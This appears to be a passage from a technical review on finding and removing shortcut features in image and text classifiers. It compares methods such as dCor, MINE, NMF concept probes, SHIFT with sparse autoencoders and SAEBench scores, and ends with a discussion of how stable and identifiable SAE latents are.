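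The three tasks were classifying digits as low or high, with line thickness as the shortcut; detecting fluid around the lungs in the CheXpert collection of X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut; and detecting deposits called drusen in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, on test data with the correlation reversed. The numbers in brackets give a simple classifier's accuracy in predicting the shortcut from the diagnosis block on balanced data, where 50% means that no information about the shortcut has leaked into the block.

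| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 (80) | 46 (85) | 74 (84) |
| Rebalancing | 97 (84) | 84 (67) | 90 (80) |
| Adversarial | 96 (59) | 64 (69) | 93 (76) |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 (55) | 72 (61) | 92 (65) |
| dCor | 92 (64) | 49 (76) | 88 (77) |
| dCor + rebalancing | 98 (52) | 85 (54) | 98 (55) |
| MINE | 98 (48) | 85 (52) | 97 (53) |
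| MINE + rebalancing | 97 (52) | 84 (50) | 97 (54) |
| MMD | 91 (72) | 49 (82) | 82 (88) |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 (98) | 77 (60) | 93 (96) |

Müller and Berens conclude that dCor with rebalancing is the most consistent combination. It has the best or joint-best AUROC on every task, but it beats rebalancing alone by only one point on the digits and X-rays. The difference is substantial only on the retinal scans, where the results for rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of 9 points across training runs. For anyone who only wants a more robust classifier, rebalancing alone provides most of the benefit.

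After rebalancing alone, however, the shortcut was still easy to read from the diagnosis block (numbers in brackets), even on the digits, where the AUROC was 97%. The network encoded line thickness without relying on it much. Rebalancing makes the shortcut less useful for prediction but doesn't penalize the network for encoding it. Someone who needs a diagnosis block free of the shortcut should add dCor or use MINE.

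dCor probably gave weak results without rebalancing because its penalty conflicts with accurate prediction. If the two labels match in 95% of the images, blocks that predict both labels correctly will be strongly dependent, which the penalty discourages. Rebalancing removes this conflict, but MINE did well without it, so the conflict can't be the whole explanation. However, MINE took 501 minutes to train on the digits, while dCor with rebalancing took three.

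MMD did badly at keeping the shortcut out of the diagnosis block. Müller and Berens suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula also seems to have a more basic problem. It compares the distributions of the two blocks rather than measuring their dependence, so two identical blocks would incur no penalty.

The benefit of all these methods depends on how strong the shortcut is. On the digits, none of them helped noticeably until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of the training images, but at 98% the best ones raised the AUROC by 25 to 30 points. The benchmark covers one known shortcut at a time, and Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when one becomes unavailable.

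### When to fit a model to the data

Fitting a VAE to the data makes most sense before there is a classifier to audit, for example when a hospital is deciding whether to train on a collection of X-rays or to release it. It is also useful when several classifiers will use the same data, or when the auditor cannot access the classifier. It suits shortcuts that affect a large part of the image, such as zoom level, position or colour, and especially those that cannot be localised with a heatmap.

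An unsupervised VAE is a poor choice for detecting small artefacts. Müller and colleagues reduced their images to 128 by 128 pixels, and a marker of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 0.6% of such an image. A VAE with 32 latents lowers its loss more by encoding the patient's position and build. A supervised block like the one in Chroma-VAE, which captured the blue square, is more likely to capture the marker because the marker helps to predict the label.

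An auditor who already knows the shortcut and has labels for it doesn't need to search for it with a VAE. Rebalancing is the sensible first step if the data contain exceptions to the shortcut that can be repeated. If there are none, Chroma-VAE and SITAR can still improve on standard training, but their worst-group accuracies on photographs, between 11% and 61%, are too low for serious use. Collecting some exceptions would probably help more.

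An auditor who has the classifier should use it as well as the training data. One option is to use the classifier when training a generator, so that the generator's latents reflect what changes the classifier's output. Another is to look for the factors in the classifier's activations.

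## Decomposing the activations of the model under audit

A VAE fitted to chest X-rays describes whatever varies between them, including much that the classifier never registers. To narrow the search to what the classifier encodes, an auditor can cut the classifier in two at some layer:

$$f(x) = h(a), \qquad a = g(x)$$

The first part, $g$, computes the activation $a$, and the second part, $h$, turns it into an output. If the output depends on the image only through $a$, two images with the same activation get the same output. A factor that does not affect $a$ therefore can't be a shortcut for this classifier, however well it predicts the label.

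Small features that affect a classifier's output are also easier to find in its activations than in the images. Encoding a small text marker in the corner of an X-ray does little to lower a VAE's loss, but a classifier that uses the marker has to represent it strongly enough to change the output. Once the auditor has found the factor, they can alter it in the activation and run $h$ on the result, without having to decode a realistic image.

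Identifiability is still a problem, because the auditor is again fitting a factor model, this time to activations. Activations can also contain features that $h$ doesn't use, so finding a feature there doesn't prove that $h$ relies on it.

Removing a known shortcut is much easier than finding an unknown one, because labels for the shortcut show which factors to remove. Many published results concern removal, so they are only weak evidence that a method can find an unknown shortcut.

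### Non-negative concepts from image patches

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for unknown shortcuts in image classifiers without changing the classifier's weights. They need held-out images with class labels, but no labels for the shortcut. They first break the activations into parts, which they call concepts:

1. Choose a layer that follows a ReLU, so that no activation is negative. Vitry and colleagues use the last such layer before the output.
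2. For each class, collect the images that the model assigns to it and cut them into patches, about 50 pixels across for photographs.
3. Enlarge the patches, run them through $g$, and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$.
4. Approximate $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. This is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF):

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|^2$$

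Each column of $W$ is a concept, a direction in activation space, and $U$ records how much of each concept every patch contains. The researchers use ten concepts per class for photographs. For a whole image with activation $a$, the amounts $u(a)$ are the non-negative numbers that bring $W u(a)$ closest to $a$.

The ban on negative numbers excludes many of the rotations that trouble classical factor analysis, but not every mixture. Suppose the activations contain a bird concept $w_b$ and a water concept $w_w$, in amounts $u_b$ and $u_w$, and that every activation with water in it has at least half as much bird. Then

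$$u_b\,w_b + u_w\,w_w = \big(u_b - \tfrac12 u_w\big)\,w_b + u_w\,\big(w_w + \tfrac12 w_b\big)$$

Everything on the right-hand side is also nonnegative, so NMF could equally return a "water" concept with some bird in it. Cutting the images into patches helps because a patch of open water has $u_b = 0$, which would make the first amount on the right negative and so rules out this mixture. This doesn't help with a shortcut that never appears alone in a patch.

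### A gradient probe on the model's mistakes

The next stage uses the model's errors to rank the concepts. If the model mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the image still shows a waterbird, so the missing evidence is more likely to be water. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the image probably contains water. Correcting the first kind of error should therefore mean adding the water concept, and correcting the second should mean removing it.

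To see which concepts a correction would change, Vitry and colleagues compute the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$ and take one gradient step on the activation instead of on the weights:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L\big(h(a), y\big)$$

They set any negative entries of $a'$ to zero and compute the amounts of the concepts again. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if the activation contains any of concept $k$, and 0 otherwise. For a given class, call its images that the model assigned elsewhere the misses (false negatives), and call other images that the model assigned to it the false alarms (false positives). The bias score is

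$$S_k = \tfrac12\Big(\underset{\text{misses}}{\text{mean}}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \underset{\text{false alarms}}{\text{mean}}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\Big)$$

For example, suppose the model misses 100 waterbirds. The water concept is present in 10 of them before the step and in 80 after it, a rise of 0.7. It is present in 45 of 50 false alarms before the step and in 15 after it, a fall of 0.6. The score is 0.65, and Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a suspected shortcut.

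The assumption behind the score is that core features are present in the misses and absent from the false alarms. Some algebra shows how much depends on this. With two classes and a linear output layer that has weight vectors $w_y$ for the correct class and $w_o$ for the other, the step is

$$a' - a = d\,(1 - p_y)\,(w_y - w_o)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. All the misses move in the same direction, and all the false alarms move in the opposite one. That direction contains everything the classifier counts as evidence for the class, core and spurious alike, so the gradient can't tell them apart. The difference comes from what was there before the step.

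The researchers set $d$ to 20,000, which is probably large enough to swamp the original activation. A concept that supports the class is then almost always present after the step on a miss, and almost never after the step on a false alarm. The score reduces to roughly

$$S_k \approx \tfrac12\big(1 - P(k \text{ present} \mid \text{miss}) + P(k \text{ present} \mid \text{false alarm})\big)$$

An ideal shortcut scores 1 and an ideal core feature scores 0. A supporting concept that is equally common in both kinds of error scores 0.5, just below the threshold.

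In medicine the assumption could easily fail. A classifier may miss a slightly collapsed lung because the lung's edge barely shows, and it may raise a false alarm because a fold of skin looks like that edge. If the concept for the lung's edge is present in 30% of the misses and 70% of the false alarms, its score is about 0.7. The auditor would then flag a feature that the classifier ought to use.

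### Gains on photographs, and what the flagged concepts show

To test whether the flagged concepts matter, Vitry and colleagues subtract them from each image's activation, rescale the result to the activation's original length, and run it through $h$. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Unchanged model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
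|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The gain of 17.9 points on Waterbirds is convincing. NMF reliably found a concept whose strongest patches were almost all background, and the flagged concepts showed plants for landbirds and open sea for waterbirds. Average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA the gain is 10.4 points, but the random control varied by 17.9 points between runs, so some random removals may have done just as well. Retraining with group labels is still far better, reaching 87% to 93% on Waterbirds (with a larger network) and 81% to 89% on CelebA.

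On CelebA, the flagged concepts barely match the known shortcut, gender. Their average correlation with the gender label was 0.16, against 0.12 for the other concepts, and none exceeded 0.4. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures for the background were 0.39 and 0.15. Gender is spread over the whole face, but the patches produced concepts for hair, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. Several of these are plausible stand-ins for gender. But one concept flagged for the blond class shows long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suspect that it encodes the length, but an auditor looking at the same patches could reasonably conclude that it encodes the colour, which is the core feature.

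In Coloured MNIST, the shortcut is the colour, which covers exactly the same pixels as the digit. Removing the flagged concepts reduced performance on the worst group. The researchers think the removal also took away information about the digit's shape.

Even in networks with no shortcut, trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label, the method flagged one or two concepts on average. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would have avoided these false alarms but made the method less sensitive. The biased networks were trained on data in which the digit nine was usually grey, yet no run flagged a concept for it. The researchers think that the network treats grey as the default and does not strongly encode it. An auditor should therefore be wary that the method may miss shortcuts based on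 the absence of something, such as treating a missing chest drain as a sign of health.

The scoring uses no labels for the shortcut, so the method does try to find an unknown one. However, Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold and patch size on data where they knew the shortcut, then reused them on CelebA. The method also needs classifier errors. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes only 30 errors on 1,000 images, and if the held-out images share the training data's correlation, few of those errors will involve the shortcut.

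### A person removes the irrelevant latents

A sparse autoencoder gives many more factors than ten concepts per class, and a person can judge whether each one is relevant to the task instead of relying on the pattern of errors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure SHIFT and tests it on a classifier that had to distinguish professors from nurses in short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so no one could tell from the labels whether the task was to classify profession or gender.

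The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers trained SAEs on several components in each of its layers and then took these steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. With $m$ as the loss on the correct label, the effect of setting latent $z_k$ to zero is

$$m(x \mid z_k = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -z_k\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_k}$$

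2. Keep the latents with a large effect and inspect each of them. The researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activate the latent most, and at the words that become more or less likely without it.
3. Set every latent that seems irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still switched off.

The approximation in the first step uses a single gradient, so one pass can cover every latent. For greater accuracy, the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and each latent's actual value. This left 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote feminine language in women's biographies. The table shows how the classifiers performed on balanced data, which also contained male nurses and female professors.

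| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

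The retrained classifier performs nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. Rebalancing could not have achieved this, because there were no male nurses to oversample. A person who understood the task supplied the information missing from the labels, and their choice of features worked at least as well as an automatic choice based on gender labels. The SAE was essential because hardly any of the model's individual neurons were interpretable.

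SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, so it can in principle find an unknown one. But the researchers judged the latents themselves, and they had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. Judges who didn't know might have kept some of the 55 latents. The SAEs also left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and any shortcut in that remainder stays in the classifier undetected. As with the VAE, an auditor would also have to check that the latents are stable between training runs and don't mix several features.

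Judging 67 latents takes an afternoon, but larger models could require judging many more. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies. Another option is to pay reviewers. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 online workers reviewed the five most important internal features for each of 768 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They judged 468 of the 3,840 pairs of class and feature to be spurious. At ten cents per answer and about five answers per pair, this cost roughly $1,900. The workers only had to decide whether a feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Reviewers using these categories would miss gender as a shortcut, because it belongs to the person in the picture, and reviewers of X-rays would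 need to know some radiology.

### The automated score uses labels for the shortcut

Researchers who compare SAEs can't have a person inspect the latents of hundreds of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore automated SHIFT in two ways. In one version a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaces the person and rates how closely each latent relates to the profession. After some work on the instructions, its agreement with human ratings reached a kappa of 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the other version there is no judge. The researchers train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict gender, and remove the latents that contribute most to it. The contribution of latent $k$ is

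$$(d_k \cdot p)\,\big(\bar z_k^{\,+} - \bar z_k^{\,-}\big)$$

where $d_k$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, $p$ is the weight vector of the probe, and the bars denote the latent's average value in the two gender groups.

The second version is faster and cheaper, and it became the standard. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use it for their spurious correlation removal score, one of eight measures in a widely used benchmark. The score compares the accuracy on balanced data before removal ($A_{\text{base}}$), after removal ($A_{\text{abl}}$), and for a classifier trained directly on the intended label ($A_{\text{oracle}}$):

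$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose a biased classifier gets 60% of professions right, an unbiased one would get 95%, and removing 20 latents raises the biased one's accuracy to 81%. The score is the 21-point gain divided by the 35-point gap, or 0.6. If the latents had also contained information about the profession, accuracy might have fallen to 53%, for a score of −0.2.

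A high score means that the SAE represents gender in a few latents that one can remove without much damage. The procedure uses gender labels to choose those latents, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could have found them without knowing about gender. In the 2024 experiments, scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81 across SAEs. That supports using the unfiltered score, which takes less compute, to rank SAEs, but not to estimate how often an uninformed auditor would succeed.

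The score also uses average accuracy, which can hide low accuracy on one group. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the latents chosen by a person and those chosen using gender labels both gave 88.5% average accuracy, so each would score 0.86, but their worst-group accuracies differed by 13 points.

Better labels or a better SAE can raise the numbers further. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained SAEs that specialise in rare concepts and reported 88.5% in what is apparently the worst group, against 76.0% for SHIFT with general-purpose SAEs. But it used gender labels to choose the latents, so this result is also about removing a known shortcut.

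Among the more than 200 SAEs in SAEBench, the original ReLU design did worst at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did best, even though they reconstruct activations slightly less well than some other designs. Larger dictionaries lowered the score for most designs, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary splits a broad feature such as gender into many narrow ones, so that removing 20 latents no longer removes all of it. An auditor should therefore not choose an SAE by dictionary size or reconstruction error alone.

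These rankings depend on the model. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) introduces a newer method that requires each latent's encoder and dictionary directions to have an inner product of one. This improved the score at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it did so only when more than about 110 latents were active at a time. Below that, ordinary training was slightly better.

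### Muting latents in image classifiers

For images, too, most experiments start from a known shortcut. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) split the training images by whether the shortcut was present and set to zero every latent that was clearly more active when it was. In the best layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where they treated gender as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, it rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Setting the model's own neurons to zero in the same way helped less on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The shortcut's influence was therefore hard to remove from CLIP even with labels for the shortcut.

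Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues got larger but very uneven gains in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026. They trained an SAE on the classifier's last layer before the output and used a small set of labelled images to measure how strongly each latent correlated with the presence of the shortcut. They then muted the 1% of latents with the highest correlations and passed the reconstructed activation to the unchanged output layer.

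The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images in each of the four groups. The two alternatives, DFR and SUBG, use the same labels to rebalance the data. DFR retrains the output layer on balanced groups, and SUBG trains on equal-sized samples from each group. In this version of ISIC, 0.5% of the malignant images contain a plaster, so accuracy can be reported for malignant images with plasters, a group that is usually empty.

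| Dataset and network | Unchanged model | DFR | SUBG | Latents muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% |

On ISIC with ResNet50, muting more than doubles the accuracy, while both alternatives make the model worse. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older and simpler network, rebalancing beats muting by 12 to 17 points. Muting can only help if the SAE finds latents that carry the shortcut and little else, and whether it does seems to depend on the network. Muting's advantage also shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 200 images per group, DFR reaches 73.0% on ISIC with ResNet50, and both alternatives overtake muting on ISIC with AlexNet. Muting is therefore most attractive when labels are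 very scarce or when one class has none. With labels from only two of the four groups, both in the same class, it reaches 74.3% on ISIC with ResNet50.

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of latents that they muted. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply and then stayed level until they had muted over 70% of the latents. They take this as a sign that the SAE separates shortcut and core features stably. It does suggest that the latents the classifier needs to recognise the bird are near the bottom of the ranking, but it also means that muting most of the other latents had no effect on accuracy.

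Suppose that 1% of the latents encode the background, 25% encode the bird, and the rest are inactive or have no effect on the output. Muting them in order of their correlation with the background would produce the same sharp rise and long plateau. Inactive latents are common, and Brzozowski and Chung found that about 20% of the latents in ordinary SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions never activate. The plateau would also appear if many latents encoded overlapping information about the bird, so that the classifier could still identify the bird from the remaining 30%.

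The plateau is convenient for someone who only wants a more robust classifier, because the exact share of latents muted hardly matters. But if muting anywhere between a few per cent and 70% of the latents gives the same accuracy, an auditor who has to name the shortcut can't tell from the accuracy which latents encode the background. The steep part of the curve is more informative, because each additional latent muted there changes the accuracy. Muting random latents in the same proportions, as Joseph and colleagues did for their own selections, would show how much of the plateau is due to redundancy.

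### A language model judges chest X-ray features

The chest drain is a hard case for methods that use only images. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to find this shortcut with an SAE and a language model. They trained a linear classifier for collapsed lungs on activations from RAD-DINO, an existing image encoder for X-rays. Of the 1,152 training images, half showed a collapsed lung with a drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

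The search had four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 12,288 directions on the encoder's activations, with 64 of them active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate the two diagnoses in the training images.
3. Have the language model Claude Opus 5.5 describe what each feature highlights and score it from 0 to 10. One prompt asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. A more general prompt asked whether it marked a spurious cue instead of evidence of a collapsed lung.
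4. Use the features that scored at least 8 to sort 600 X-rays, separately for each diagnosis, and compare the activations of the top 40% with those of the bottom 40%. The average difference gives a direction $v$ for the suspected shortcut, and the variation in the differences gives further directions.

The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on these directions. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a single direction $v$, the simplest version adds $\lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2$ to the loss. The penalty is zero if moving the activation along $v$ leaves the output unchanged, even if the drain remains easy to read from the activations.

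This worked well as a search. The prompt about tubes selected 24 features and the general prompt selected 38. Both sets included features for drains crossing the lung at various angles, and the general set also included features for heart monitor leads, text at the edge of the image and black borders. In both cases, projecting the direction that the researchers had computed from real drain labels onto the span of the resulting directions preserved about 98% of its length. The diagnoses alone could not have separated the drain from the disease. As in SHIFT, a judge with knowledge of the task, here a language model, supplied the missing information.

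However, the search relied partly on drain labels. The researchers needed them to balance the 600 X-rays, so that each diagnosis had equal numbers with and without drains, and to select settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The general prompt also gave a strong hint by mentioning medical equipment. An auditor with an unfamiliar archive would have neither the labels nor the hint.

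The improvement in the classifier is harder to assess. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty with the language model's features matched or exceeded the balanced result. But each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error is about ten points. The comparison therefore can't establish that the penalty is better than balanced training. An accuracy of 56% in a binary classification is also of little clinical use.

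The list of suspected cues is more useful to an auditor than the accuracy, because it includes cues the researchers had not labelled, such as the monitor leads and the text. But steps 1 to 4 never use the classifier's weights, so they show what the encoder represents and what predicts the diagnosis, some of which the classifier may ignore. Because the penalty covered all the suspected cues at once, the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them. The auditor would still have to change the leads, the text and the drain separately and check whether the classifier's diagnosis changes.

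## Checking that the learned factors are stable and correct

Suppose an SAE trained on a classifier's activations has a latent that seems to detect chest drains. Before testing whether the classifier relies on this latent, an auditor should check whether a second training run produces the same latent, and whether the latent tracks drains alone or a mixture of drains and disease. Retraining shows how repeatable the latent is and requires only compute. It can't rule out a mixture, because the same mixture can appear in every run.

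### Matching latents across training runs

The auditor trains the same SAE several times on the same activations and changes only the random seed. The latents come out in a different order each time, so the auditor has to pair them up. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two latents' directions in the dictionary, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two dictionaries with $K$ directions each, $d_i$ and $d'_i$, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

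$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Suppose one run has a latent for open water and a latent for waves, and the other run has two candidate matches. The open water latent has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with the first and second candidates, and the waves latent has cosines of 0.85 and 0.30. Pairing the most similar latents first would match open water with the first candidate and waves with the second, for an average of 0.60. The Hungarian algorithm swaps these pairings, which raises the average to 0.825.

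The algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers often count only pairs with a cosine above a threshold such as 0.7. Chance alone won't produce such a match, since among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15. But 0.7 is still a loose threshold because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. An even mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

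Researchers have disagreed about how stable SAEs are. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that the dictionaries of TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries of each code, are fairly stable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the dictionaries and the codes separately, which explains part of the disagreement.

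One study trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the small language model Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity between matched latents from two runs was 0.81. The study also measured how much the active latents overlapped on the same input, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in at least one. This overlap was only 0.40, so roughly 23 of the 40 active latents agreed. An auditor who plans to report one particular latent should check its match in every run, because an average over 4,096 latents gives little information about any one of them.

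### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for SAEs in terms of repeatability. Take two independent training runs on unlimited data, with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, for some small $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$,

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z \;\text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \epsilon_D$$

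where $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition does not mention true factors, so an auditor can check it on any model.

The condition on the codes is there for a reason. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary exactly, reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents. Their proof places four directions in one plane. Let $c$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit directions for a core feature and a shortcut, and let the dictionary contain

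$$d_1 = c, \quad d_2 = s, \quad d_3 = \frac{c + 0.5\,s}{\sqrt{1.25}}, \quad d_4 = \frac{0.5\,c + s}{\sqrt{1.25}}$$

An activation with one unit of each feature then has two exact descriptions:

$$c + s \;=\; d_1 + d_2 \;\approx\; 0.745\,d_3 + 0.745\,d_4$$

When the encoder uses $d_1$ and $d_2$, the auditor sees a pure shortcut latent at full strength, but that latent is inactive on the same image when the encoder uses $d_3$ and $d_4$. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether training produces one.

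The restricted isometry property rules out this ambiguity. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every code $z$ with few active latents. In other words, any small set of directions must be nearly perpendicular, so that no combination of them comes close to cancelling out. Nobody can check every set of 40 latents out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version, which applies the condition only to sets of latents that occur in the data. More precisely, it covers all the latents active on either of two inputs. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ from the data give the same reconstruction, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ uses only latents from such a combined set. The left-hand inequality then forces $z = z'$ whenever $\delta$ is below 1. In the example above, the combined set contains all four directions, which do cancel, so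 the condition fails.

To measure how close a set $S$ of directions is to perpendicular, Nelson and colleagues use a quantity that works out as

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

They compute the score for the latents that respond most strongly to an input, using twice as many latents as the SAE keeps active. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, while 80 random directions in the same space would score about 0.10.

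They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet the approximate condition, both reconstruct the data well, and the data are varied enough. They strengthened one assumption about variety after a computer-checked version of the proof exposed a gap. The data are varied enough only if, among other things, each latent is the only one shared by some pair of inputs. A drain that appears only beside a collapsed lung fails this requirement, because any two X-rays that share the drain also share the collapse. So the guarantee doesn't cover a shortcut that never appears without the core feature.

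### Gains from a modified SAE

Nelson and colleagues used the theory to modify the TopK SAE in three stages. AbsTopK, an existing variant, keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite. The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds a penalty on $\mathcal{R}(S)$. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

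On synthetic data from a known random dictionary, the three changes together raised the overlap in active latents from 0.11 to 0.997. This test somewhat favored the new design, because the synthetic codes included negative values, which an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent with a single latent. The table shows the results on real activations from Pythia-160M and the image encoder DINOv2.

| SAE | Pythia: cosine of directions | Pythia: overlap of active latents | Pythia: reconstruction error | DINOv2: cosine of directions | DINOv2: overlap of active latents | DINOv2: reconstruction error |
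|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.217 |
| AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.235 |
| iSAE | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.237 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.191 |

No version improves both reconstruction and the overlap of active latents. On the language model, allowing negative codes without the penalty gives the best agreement between runs, and adding the penalty reduces that gain. On the image encoder, the penalty helps. The five-step encoder reconstructs best on both models, but its runs agree least about which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation.

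An auditor can treat AbsTopK or iSAE as a modest improvement in repeatability, but neither made shortcuts easier to remove. On SAEBench's removal score for Pythia-160M, the ordinary TopK SAE got 0.38 and the other three got between 0.29 and 0.35. This may be because the test sets latents to zero, which has a clearer meaning when codes can't be negative.

### Feature hedging

Suppose that 30% of X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain, 10% show both and the rest show neither. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit directions for the collapse and the drain in the classifier's activations, and suppose that the SAE has only one latent for the two of them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study a toy model with these proportions. If the latent points along $f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta$ and the SAE reconstructs as well as it can along that direction, the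 expected squared error is

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that followed only the collapse would have $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, which gives $\theta \approx 17$ degrees. Minimizing the error therefore produces a collapse latent with some drain mixed in. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. An SAE without enough latents for two correlated features can lower its error by reconstructing both imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

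The error has a single minimum, so every run should end up there, whatever its seed, and the runs would agree perfectly on a latent that is wrong. Stability is necessary, because two runs that give conflicting accounts of the same activations can't both be right, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is correct or that a person has named the latent properly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature can recur across dictionaries without meaning what its label suggests.

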